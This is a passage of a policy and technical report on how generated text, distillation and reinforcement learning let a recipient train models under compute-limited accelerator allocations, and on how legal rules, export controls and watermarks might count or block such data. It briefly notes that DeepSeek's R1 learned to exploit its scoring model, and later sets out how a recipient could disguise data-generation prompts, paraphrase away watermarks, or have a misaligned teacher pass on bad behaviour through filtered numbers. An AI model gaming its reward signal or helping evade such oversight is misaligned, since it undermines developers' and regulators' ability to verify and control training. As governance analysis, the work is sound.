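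Zhao and colleagues report gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Two 7-billion-weight models trained only on code puzzles gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, whereas code models trained on expert-written problems gained 0.65 on average. Zhao and colleagues' model scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and code than earlier models trained on human-written problems. All the models started from weights pre-trained on human text, so "zero data" refers only to this last stage of training.

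*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) extended the approach to programs in the language Rust, using formal proof as the grader. A proof covers every possible input, so a model cannot pass by exploiting gaps in a set of tests. Results improved smoothly as the model wrote more questions and went through more rounds. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applied the approach to long agent tasks that span several applications, with no tasks, demonstrations or reward labels from people. A model that interacted with the software before writing each task did better on all four reported measures than one that wrote each task in one go, and adding subtasks improved results further. On the measure with the lowest scores, the one-go version reached 4.8, the interactive version 24.7, and the version with subtasks 42.9. These results are some of the first evidence that models can generate their own training tasks for the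 kind of work where DeepSeek's 800,000 examples offered little.

Small-scale results of this kind need some caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several projects that had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest student model. One had reported gains of 10–15%, but the replication found no statistically significant improvement. Two others gained modestly on AIME 2024 but little on AIME 2025, which suggests their models had adapted to the older test. Only DeepScaleR showed solid gains across all the tests.

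### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output without a grader can make it worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to this effect, which they called model collapse, in 2024. When each generation learned only from text generated by the previous one, rare content disappeared first, and the output became less varied and then less accurate.

For example, suppose one line in 100 of the original text mentions a rare disease, and each generation trains on 100 lines sampled from the previous generation's text. The chance that the first sample contains no mention is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the mentions are gone, no later generation can recover them. If each model copies the proportions in its sample exactly, the disease eventually disappears in 99% of cases, and in the remaining 1% every line ends up mentioning it.

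If each generation instead trains on the original 100 lines plus everything that later models wrote, the original mention never leaves the training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes several later studies that support keeping real data. According to that review, collapse typically appears within a few generations when training includes too little fresh human text, and becomes inevitable when it includes none.

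Newer results suggest the remedy is less complete than it seemed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It also cites evidence that biased selection can speed up the loss of variety, which matters here because a grader selects samples deliberately. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that mixing in a small, fixed share of human text is not enough, and concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

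Model collapse is still a weak safeguard for a provider. A recipient that has a base model's training text can keep it, and would add very little synthetic data by comparison. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 0.03% as many tokens as V3's pre-training data. The recipient can also use a grader. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), reinforcement learning on synthetic data restores the usual gains from scale when a signal of correctness is available. It also reports that other researchers doubt whether self-improvement lasts, and that some have found gains reversing during post-training. Collapse would be a more serious obstacle to a recipient replacing most of its pre-training text with its model's writing over several generations.

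### Work that no program can grade

The methods that improved models the most all had a reliable grader, which much valuable work lacks. Guo and colleagues say that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open problem. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and used a scoring model only briefly, because R1 learned to exploit it.

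A recipient can use inference to build some graders. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that did not publish their test cases. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then removed tests that rejected known correct solutions and kept those that caught known wrong ones. Inference produced most of the grader, but DeepSeek still needed solutions that the sites had already judged.

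For essays, Ord suggests generating many drafts, editing them over several rounds, and keeping those that a model rates highest for originality, insight and accuracy. This may improve the essays, but only as far as the model can judge which are better.

When checking an answer is as hard as producing it, a trainer can replace the check with a majority vote among the model's own answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) used this method to train a model with 3 billion weights on questions it wrote itself. The model scored 94.8% and 60.0% on two tests, compared with 82.6% and 55.3% for a version rewarded only for the format of its answers. Voting reinforces whatever the model already tends to say. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the majority of 15 votes right 79% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only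 21% of the time, so training on the vote makes the model worse.

A recipient might also have a large base model on its outside cluster and only a small, older model approved for its allocation. OpenAI researchers tested a similar arrangement in 2023, calling it weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a much smaller model of about GPT-2's ability. GPT-4 did better than the smaller model, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the researchers changed the loss to let it disagree with the labels. It did much worse at judging which chat replies people would prefer.

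Such a student can surpass its supervisor because random mistakes largely cancel out. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the correct label is still the most common one for each kind of example. But if the supervisor always gets a certain kind of problem wrong, the student learns that mistake. The larger model had also acquired most of the relevant ability in pre-training, so the labels mainly showed it which task to perform. A weak supervisor running on an allocation could therefore help a recipient get more out of a strong base model, but could not replace the base model.

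### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Even with a good grader, each further gain may need far more computing than the last. Ord tried to measure this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), relying mainly on two graphs that OpenAI released with o1. Both plot AIME scores against computing on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more inference on each problem raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

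Inference thus added about 30 points for each tenfold increase, and reinforcement learning about half as many. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference but four in reinforcement learning, a factor of 10,000. That estimate is rounded, since the rise from 33% to 66% implies a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI graph of training from o1 to o3 supports the 10,000 figure, with the score climbing from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. This fits his rule if each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, though for GPT-5 that is an assumption.

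Ord combined this with older estimates that increasing pre-training 100-fold helps about as much as increasing inference 1,000-fold. Reinforcement learning would then have to grow a million-fold to match one jump between GPT generations. He attributes this inefficiency to how little the model learns from each rollout. In the example with a 10% success rate, the 16 verdicts together contain about 7.5 bits of information. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, the model has to write 80,000 tokens to get those bits, whereas in pre-training every token provides a correction.

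Developers have still been able to scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they began with so little of it. If it added 1% to the cost of pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3, a tenfold increase raised the total cost by only about a tenth. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected that one or two further jumps in reasoning might remain before cheap growth ended.

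Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000-fold figure deserved "a grain of salt". It accepted that extra inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already do. But the figure relies on slopes taken from a few points on graphs without numbers on the computing axis, and such slopes may depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Better algorithms can also change them. In one comparison, a method called Scaled RL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though the comparison used much less computing than o1 did. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was a small part of the total cost, so Epoch AI thinks the returns have probably improved since.

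Ord found another version of OpenAI's graph that includes the missing numbers and confirms the 100-fold range, which weakens the objection about them. The other objections hold. Almost all the evidence comes from one company, much of it from one mathematics test, and companies have not published what further reinforcement learning has added to their models since.

Ord's slope gives a rough estimate of a recipient's gain from moving generation onto an allocation. In the measurements described earlier, the move let the same training cluster make between 3.6 and nearly eight times as many updates. At about 15 points for each tenfold increase, that would add 8 to 13 points on AIME, or two to four of its 30 problems. If better algorithms have doubled the slope, the gain is 17 to 27 points. Both estimates assume a model that scores in the middle of the test's range, and one that already scores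 95% has little room to improve.

A recipient starting from a base model with no reinforcement learning would gain far more, as R1-Zero did. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference. A comparison based on test scores would miss that.

### Ord's loop

Ord's larger concern is that developers could combine the two kinds of scaling in a loop he calls iterated distillation and amplification, which applies AlphaGo Zero's cycle to language models. A developer lets a model reason at great length to produce better answers than it gives quickly, then trains a new model of similar size to match their quality without the long reasoning. The new model can then reason at length to produce even better answers for the next round of training.

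An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb for how much the extra inference adds:

effective scale = (powers of ten in pre-training) + 0.7 × (powers of ten in extra inference)

A model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would thus perform like one pre-trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. If training could transfer all of that gain to a new model, each round of generating data and training on it would match a large increase in pre-training, and most of the computing would be inference.

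Ord lists several ways this could fail. The gains might level off after a few rounds, each new model might have to be larger than the last, or the rounds might take too long. The method might also work only in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. He became more cautious during 2025. In February he wrote that the method might lead to "explosive growth in capabilities", but by October he wrote of "more rapid growth". He added that developers had not yet been seen to use it successfully on language models, though there were reports that OpenAI had used many runs of o1 to train o3.

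DeepSeek's work on R1 is a short, documented version of the loop, in which sampling and grading provide the amplification. R1-Zero wrote solutions, and people and another model tidied them up. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on a few thousand of them to make Dev1, and reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2. Dev2 was the main source of the 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek used to train Dev3, a model of the same size. A last stage of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1. Guo and colleagues give scores for every stage. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge replies to general requests, and Codeforces ratings measure performance in programming contests.

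| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond, science | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

After two rounds of writing examples and training on them, the model scored only two points higher than R1-Zero in mathematics and four points lower in science. It improved much more on programming and general requests, partly because DeepSeek added material from outside the loop. DeepSeek was trying to make a readable product, not to test Ord's idea, so its results are weak evidence of what twenty rounds might do, though they do show that the gains were not automatic.

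Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for signs of the loop in public data on many companies' models and found its preconditions in place. Models have become smaller relative to the size that would make best use of their training compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Good reasoning text for training is therefore becoming much cheaper to produce. He wrote the analysis in August as a MIRI fellow, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's views.

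He concluded that the loop is "not directly observable" in his data, which come from published test results and estimates of training compute. A company could be running the loop internally without leaving a clear sign in either. The preconditions are also less certain than the 73-fold figure suggests. His estimate of the yearly fall ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how he weighted the data, and Epoch AI's estimate for reaching a fixed capability is only 5 to 10 times a year. Companies may also build smaller models simply because they cost less to run for customers.

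Some of Ruiloba Portilla's other findings suggest limits on the loop. In every period he examined, the gains from longer reasoning shrank and then stopped, which caps how much better the answers can be in each round. He estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 25 times more inference, close to Ord's rule of thumb, although the two token counts he gives as an example differ by a factor of only 14. He also cites research suggesting that below a certain size, a model cannot learn rare and complex tasks however much data it gets, so a student of fixed size may eventually stop improving. However, he measured only single runs with longer reasoning and left repeated sampling and filtering, the method in the example of 16 attempts, for future work.

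The number of rounds matters to a provider because the recipient loads a new model onto the allocation for each one. A limit on new models would prevent a process like AlphaGo Zero's, which needed more than a thousand rounds. A recipient that needed only three or four could load a new version every few months, as companies do when they upgrade the model they offer to customers.

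## Rules that count generated data as training or stop it at a border

Legal rules might help when a provider cannot tell from the hardware whether generated text is meant for customers or for training. They could count the compute used to generate training data as part of the training run, so that a developer could not stay under a compute limit by moving work onto inference hardware. They could also treat the text as a controlled good and block its export. The European Union already requires the counting, with large exceptions, but export controls on generated text itself barely exist.

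### Generated data in the European count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, counts toward that total the compute developers use before release to make a model more capable, including for pre-training, "synthetic data generation" and fine-tuning. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties themselves.

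Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, if the public cannot access a model's synthetic training data, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it toward the model's training compute, including those for text it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The Commission released the guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

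This matters most when a model rewrites text for pre-training. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. If a model of the same size had written all of the text, generation would have added 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer had kept only one version in ten, generation would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the threshold before counting any training.

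Worked solutions add very little compute toward the threshold. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the threshold. Training on those examples still brought a 32-billion-weight model close to R1's level in mathematics.

The exceptions are broad. Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The Commission does not exclude a developer's own published data from this exemption, so a developer can apparently avoid counting the compute by posting its synthetic data online before training on it. Developers may also leave out the compute used for failed data-generation experiments and for training a teacher or scoring model, so the count for a model distilled from R1 includes none of the FLOP that went into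 R1.

For models below the systemic-risk line, the Commission uses a narrower definition that counts only compute contributing directly to weight updates, which excludes generation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for V3 would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training V3's base model on the 800,000 examples takes less than a thousandth of V3's original compute.

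Developers must also disclose some information about their data. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* lists synthetic data from other AI models among the items a provider must report. This disclosure might reveal that a model was trained on generated text, but the requirement doesn't limit the amount.

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI after training, Ansari (2026) describes the EU threshold as "silent" on inference. That is fair for inference that serves users, since answering questions does not move a model closer to 10²⁵ FLOP. But it leaves out inference that generates training data, which the recital mentions.

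### American definitions and MIRI's draft

American rules have mostly used a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and paid less attention to data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above that threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same figure to define a frontier model and counts compute from the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The compute used to generate rollouts probably counts as reinforcement learning, at least when one developer runs the whole loop, but it is less clear whether the compute a teacher model uses to write worked solutions counts.

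New York's legislature took another approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these with more than $5 million of compute. It defined distillation to include training on a larger model's output, so nobody would have had to count the FLOP used to generate each sentence. The governor later obtained amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so the June text is useful mainly as an example of drafting. Its $5 million threshold would also have exempted small distilled models. Training a 32-billion-weight model on DeepSeek's examples takes 1,900 to 2,800 H100-hours, which cost less than $10,000 at $3 an hour.

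Another federal definition came in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS measured a model by the compute budget its developers set at the start of training. Solutions that a teacher model writes before the student's training starts do not fit easily into that budget, so a developer could have argued for leaving out the compute used to generate them. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

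MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets much lower limits. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and larger runs would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The draft defines a training run as a computational process that optimises a model's weights, and its examples include reinforcement learning and self-play, so rollouts in an ordinary reinforcement-learning run probably count. Using a fixed model to write solutions that train someone else's model probably does not count, because the process that generates the solutions doesn't optimise any weights. "Data generation" appears only in a separate list of methods used to create frontier models, alongside tokenizers and training algorithms.

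| Rule | Threshold | Status | Treatment of generated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Counts, including discarded text, unless public |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | No provision |
| BIS rule on model weights | 10²⁶ | Withdrawn | Unclear on a teacher's text |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Counts reinforcement learning; unclear on a teacher's text |
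| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Amended before taking effect | Covers distilled models costing over $5 million |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposal | Counts reinforcement learning; probably not a fixed model's text |

The difference in wording matters at MIRI's scale. A developer can train a model with 32 billion active weights on about 52 billion tokens, twelve times the size of DeepSeek's set, before reaching 10²² FLOP. If the rules also counted generation, and the developer used a teacher with as many active weights as the student and kept one generated token in ten, each token in the training set would take 26 FLOP per weight instead of 6. The allowance would then fall to 12 billion tokens, which is still almost three times the size of DeepSeek's set.

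Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They assume low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, which they call optimistic. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting has ambiguities and that better data can make a model more capable for the same compute. It calls the thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. It expects controls on research to limit improvements in data to some extent. But a recipient can have an existing model write better training data without new research, and the thresholds are weakest against this.

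### Attributing text to a model nobody has trained yet

A rule that counts generation must attribute the compute to a model, but often that model does not exist yet when the text is generated. Suppose a firm answers 100 million customer questions in a year, and the following year picks the best million replies to train a new model. The European example of 100 samples suggests counting everything the firm generated. But the Commission's reason was that the developer needed the discarded samples to find the good ones, whereas this firm would have generated all of its replies anyway. Counting all the replies instead of only the selected ones would multiply the generation compute attributed to the new model by 100.

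The trainer may also be a different company from the one that generated the text. A buyer of a finished data set can count its tokens, T, but the compute behind them is roughly

G = 2 × N × T × r

where N is the number of active weights in the teacher and r is the number of samples generated for each one kept. The seller may disclose neither N nor r. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, while Ruiloba Portilla gives 5.1 billion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The value of r is 1 if the seller kept everything and 59 if it was as selective as the team behind *s1*. The buyer's estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 400, while the Commission asks for estimates within 30%.

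If ten developers train on the same file, the European method counts all the compute used to generate it toward each developer's total. That makes sense for judging how capable each model might be, but not for a provider that wants to know how much of its allocation went into training, because the same FLOP would be counted ten times.

A provider could avoid tracing how each token is later used by counting every token against a budget when it is generated. A hospital's queries would then use up the same budget as worked solutions for a student model, and the effect would be a smaller allocation. The withdrawn BIS rule had this effect because it capped most countries at a total of 790 million units of chip performance through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, regardless of what the chips were used for.

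Counting generated text when somebody trains on it, rather than when it is generated, requires access to the trainer. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to show inspectors all of its training data and code. With a trustworthy record of the allocation's outputs, inspectors could search that data for matching passages. They would have to compare short overlapping passages, because a single edit changes the exact fingerprint of a whole file, and translation or paraphrase could still prevent a match. If a run were undeclared, they would have no training data to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying undeclared training runs as a separate challenge.

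Scher and colleagues' definition of a chip cluster may offer a better legal basis. The draft counts chips towards the same 16-H100 limit if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Ten H100s on an outside cluster that receive rollouts from an allocation and send back new weights seem to fit that description, so the outside cluster would become subject to inspection. A recipient that carried a fixed model's text out on a disk would have a much stronger argument that its cluster was separate from the allocation.

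### Text as an export

A border control on generated text can work only if the text crosses a border. When the provider keeps the accelerators in its own country and the recipient uses them remotely, every reply is an export, so blocking the text would block the service. When the accelerators are in the recipient's country, the text can move from the allocation to the outside cluster without crossing a border, so the provider would need a contract or treaty that controls what leaves the building.

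American export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If a model writes instructions for a controlled step in chip manufacturing, an exporter may need a licence to send them abroad, just as if an engineer had written them. A solution to a competition problem contains no such information. Unpublished computer code is generally subject to the regulations, mostly at the lowest level of control, but sending even that code to a company on the Entity List usually requires a licence. This gives the US government some power over model-written code sent to listed companies such as Zhipu, which it added in January 2025. The requirement depends on who receives the code, and would apply equally to code written by people.

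The regulations also exclude most technology and software published without restriction. A developer can therefore remove an ordinary data set from these controls by posting it publicly, which would also exclude it from the European count.

BIS's withdrawn *AI Diffusion Rule* would not have closed this route, because it controlled model weights. Perkins Coie, a law firm, explains that the rule did not cover published weights, and that it covered an unpublished model derived from a published one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total. Training on DeepSeek's examples takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The rule also covered weights that companies produced abroad with American technology, including weights they had modified after the original training, but this control still depended on the size of the training run.

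BIS gave two reasons for strict licensing of weights, and both apply equally to text. Anyone can copy and move weights with "basic computer technologies", and their spread would be difficult to stop after a single leak. BIS also assumed that a country without thousands of advanced chips could not train such weights itself. A recipient that trains an open model on a teacher model's text needs far fewer chips, although the result is smaller or less general than the models BIS had in mind.

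American sanctions law gives text stronger protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most sanctions, bars the president from using it to restrict trade in information and informational materials, whatever the format. Congress had publications, films and similar works in mind, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. The Treasury has long read the exemption as covering only works that already exist when the deal is made. On that reading, a finished data set has a good claim to the exemption, and a stronger one than text that a customer orders in advance. It is unclear whether a court would treat ten million machine-written proofs as informational materials.

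The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, rests on the same statute. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large quantities of Americans' sensitive personal data. The thresholds range from 100 people for genomic data to 100,000 for ordinary identifiers. The rule exempts informational materials and data that does not relate to an individual, so it does not cover a set of model-written proofs. It could cover transcripts of an American hospital's conversations with patients, even if a model wrote half of each one, because they contain patients' details. One of the department's examples concerns a chatbot that could reproduce the health records it was trained on, so officials had considered that models could expose personal data.

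China's rules are similar. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, require checks before companies send personal information or "important data" abroad. In March 2024, the Cyberspace Administration eased the requirements. Companies don't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or published a designation. China also restricts exports of certain technologies, including algorithms that personalise recommendations. None of these rules applies to a worked solution merely because a model in China wrote it.

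Officials have concentrated on the companies that collect text. Sanctions and the Entity List, which were among the measures Washington threatened in 2026 during its dispute with Chinese laboratories, apply to firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines an adversarial distillation attack as an attempt to copy a model's knowledge or behaviour by repeatedly querying it, and credits the term to American AI companies. A rule built on that definition would fit the complaints of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would fit poorly with a recipient that runs an open-weight teacher on hardware it has permission to use, because the teacher's owner has already made its knowledge freely available.

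### What an inspector could learn from reading the text

A law against exporting training data would be hard to enforce because the data is easy to move. A trillion tokens, more than 200 times DeepSeek's set, take up about 4 terabytes as plain text and about 2 terabytes after ordinary compression. The compressed text fits on a thumb-sized solid-state drive, or can be sent over INTELLECT-2's average connection in seven and a half hours. DeepSeek's own set would compress to under 9 gigabytes. Limiting the allocation's traffic can slow the larger transfer, but it cannot make the smaller one stand out.

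Inspectors who could read everything would learn only what the text contains, such as patients' names, controlled technical details or passages copied from a known source. They could also notice a customer who asks for 16 answers to each of 50,000 mathematics problems. That pattern is a warning sign, though companies also sample repeatedly to test a model or to take a majority vote. A careful recipient would hide this pattern by rewording the prompts and spreading them over several months of ordinary tutoring traffic.

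The replies that an operator saves for training can be identical to those it discards. Where the texts differ, the volume of replies makes inspection harder. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the upper limit Anthropic reported for its own classifier, an allocation generating 100 million replies a day would trigger 100,000 false alarms.

Ansari's survey finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference already have a commercial technical basis, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. This is discouraging for this kind of monitoring, because a state with an allocation on its own territory does operate the model itself.

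### Watermarks that survive training

Inspectors might do better if the allocation marked its text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model writes. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text determine which tokens count as "green" at each position, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to pick those. Readers see normal prose, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, of which G are green, and chance alone would make a fraction γ of them green, the score is

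z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ at 25%, a 1,000-token reply should contain about 250 green tokens by chance. If it contains 400, z is about 11, which chance can't plausibly explain.

Tom Sander and colleagues tested whether a student inherits the pattern in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had a watermarked model write instructions and answers, trained another model on a mixture of these and ordinary text, and looked for the pattern in the student. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the training even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked, and the probability of so strong a signal arising by chance was below one in 100,000. An inspector can detect a very faint bias by adding it up over many tokens. If 26% of a student's tokens are green, a single reply looks normal, but 47,000 tokens give a z of 5.

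The provider of an allocation would have to require the watermark in the approved inference software. Re-running a sample of outputs would then reveal whether an operator had switched it off. The key would have to be kept from the recipient, who could otherwise find the pattern and remove it. Even without the key, the recipient could paraphrase everything with a small model on its outside cluster. At the generation speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s running a model with 8 billion weights could rewrite DeepSeek's whole set in about two days, probably with some damage to the mathematics. Chenchen Gu and colleagues (2024) also found, in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, that a student model that had learned a watermark lost it after further training on ordinary text.

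The test also requires access to the student model, which inspectors could examine if a company sells or publishes it, but not if an army keeps it to itself. A positive result shows that the student was exposed to another model's outputs, but doesn't prove that its developer intended this. Customers post replies online and other developers' crawlers collect them, as DeepSeek says happened with V3. A faint signal might well be accidental, but a strong one across the student's mathematical writing would be hard to explain this way.

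### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading a data set can also fail to show what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

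A worse trait also passed through numbers. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it behave badly in general. Its student picked up some of that behaviour from the teacher's numbers, even though the researchers had removed those with ugly associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did. Other models used as classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the data.

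The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same, or nearly the same, weights. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Its preference for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its a to 1, so its numbers now reflect a sum of 1. A student trained to match those numbers raises both weights equally until they add up to 1. Its a ends at 0.5, which gives it half of the teacher's preference without any training on text about owls. If the numbers depended on b alone, the same training would move only b and leave the student's preference at zero. Cloud, Le and colleagues prove a general version for a single small training step, and in their experiments the traits mostly failed to pass between different families of models.

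A recipient can easily meet this condition by running a finished model such as R1 on the allocation and training V3, the base model from which DeepSeek built R1, on its outside cluster. Inspectors could not be sure that a file containing only numbers or harmless small talk would teach a model nothing else. But the experiments with language models passed on preferences and bad behaviour, and did not test whether a skill such as competition mathematics can be passed on the same way. A recipient has little reason to try this while nobody stops it from taking the worked solutions out.

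## A worked example with 10,000 accelerators and a small outside cluster

A large allocation of accelerators can generate far more text than a small outside cluster can train on. Suppose a provider supplies 10,000 accelerators on inference-only terms. Each one continuously generates 1,000 tokens a second with a model that, like R1, uses 37 billion weights per token. The recipient's outside cluster has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The cluster trains a student model with 37 billion weights, and each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP a second.

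### One day of generation

In a day, the allocation writes

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹¹ tokens

or about 1.7 terabytes at two bytes per token. DeepSeek's entire service wrote a fifth as much, 168 billion tokens, on one day in February 2025, according to Mishra (2025), in *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*.

Training once on all of this text would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, at six FLOP per weight per token. An H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at the assumed speed, so the training would take about 5,600 H100-days. The outside cluster would need almost a year to train on the text the allocation generated in a day.

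The recipient would therefore keep only the best text. The best 1% is 8.6 billion tokens, twice the size of DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples. Training once on those 8.6 billion tokens takes 56 H100-days, or three and a half days on 16 H100s. At a more cautious 25% of peak speed, it takes five and a half days.

The outside cluster can train on about 2.5 billion tokens a day, and 29 of the 10,000 accelerators can generate that many. If the recipient keeps one token in a hundred, it needs about 2,900 accelerators. The other 7,100 could serve customers all day without slowing the training.

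Ordinary spare capacity would cover nearly two thirds of the 2,900 accelerators. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account of its service, gives a peak of 278 machines in use and an average of about 227. An operator that builds for the peak therefore has 18% of its machines free on average, or about 1,800 accelerators in this example.

The recipient might run short of good problems before it ran short of inference. A day's output is 161 million attempted solutions if each is 5,355 tokens long, the average in DeepSeek's set. With 100 attempts per problem, the recipient would need 1.6 million problems a day, compared with the roughly 208,000 used to train R1-Zero. Grading also takes ordinary computing power. If a program needs one second to check each attempt, about 1,900 processor cores would have to run all day.

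Memory limits the size of the student. Training software commonly keeps a precise copy of each weight and two running averages, which take about 12 bytes per weight. A student with 37 billion weights needs 444 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes, but a model with R1's 671 billion weights would need about 8 terabytes, or 100 H100s. The outside cluster can therefore train a mid-sized model to perform more like its teacher, but it can't train a model of the teacher's size in the ordinary way.

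### Is 1,000 tokens a second realistic?

The assumed speed is close to what DeepSeek achieved. Over a full day, its 1,814 H800s generated 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 a second each, while also reading 608 billion tokens of prompts. Mishra gives a higher figure of 14,800 a second for each machine of eight H800s, or 1,850 per accelerator, probably because it leaves out the machines that were reading prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 a second from a machine with eight H100s, or about 2,800 each.

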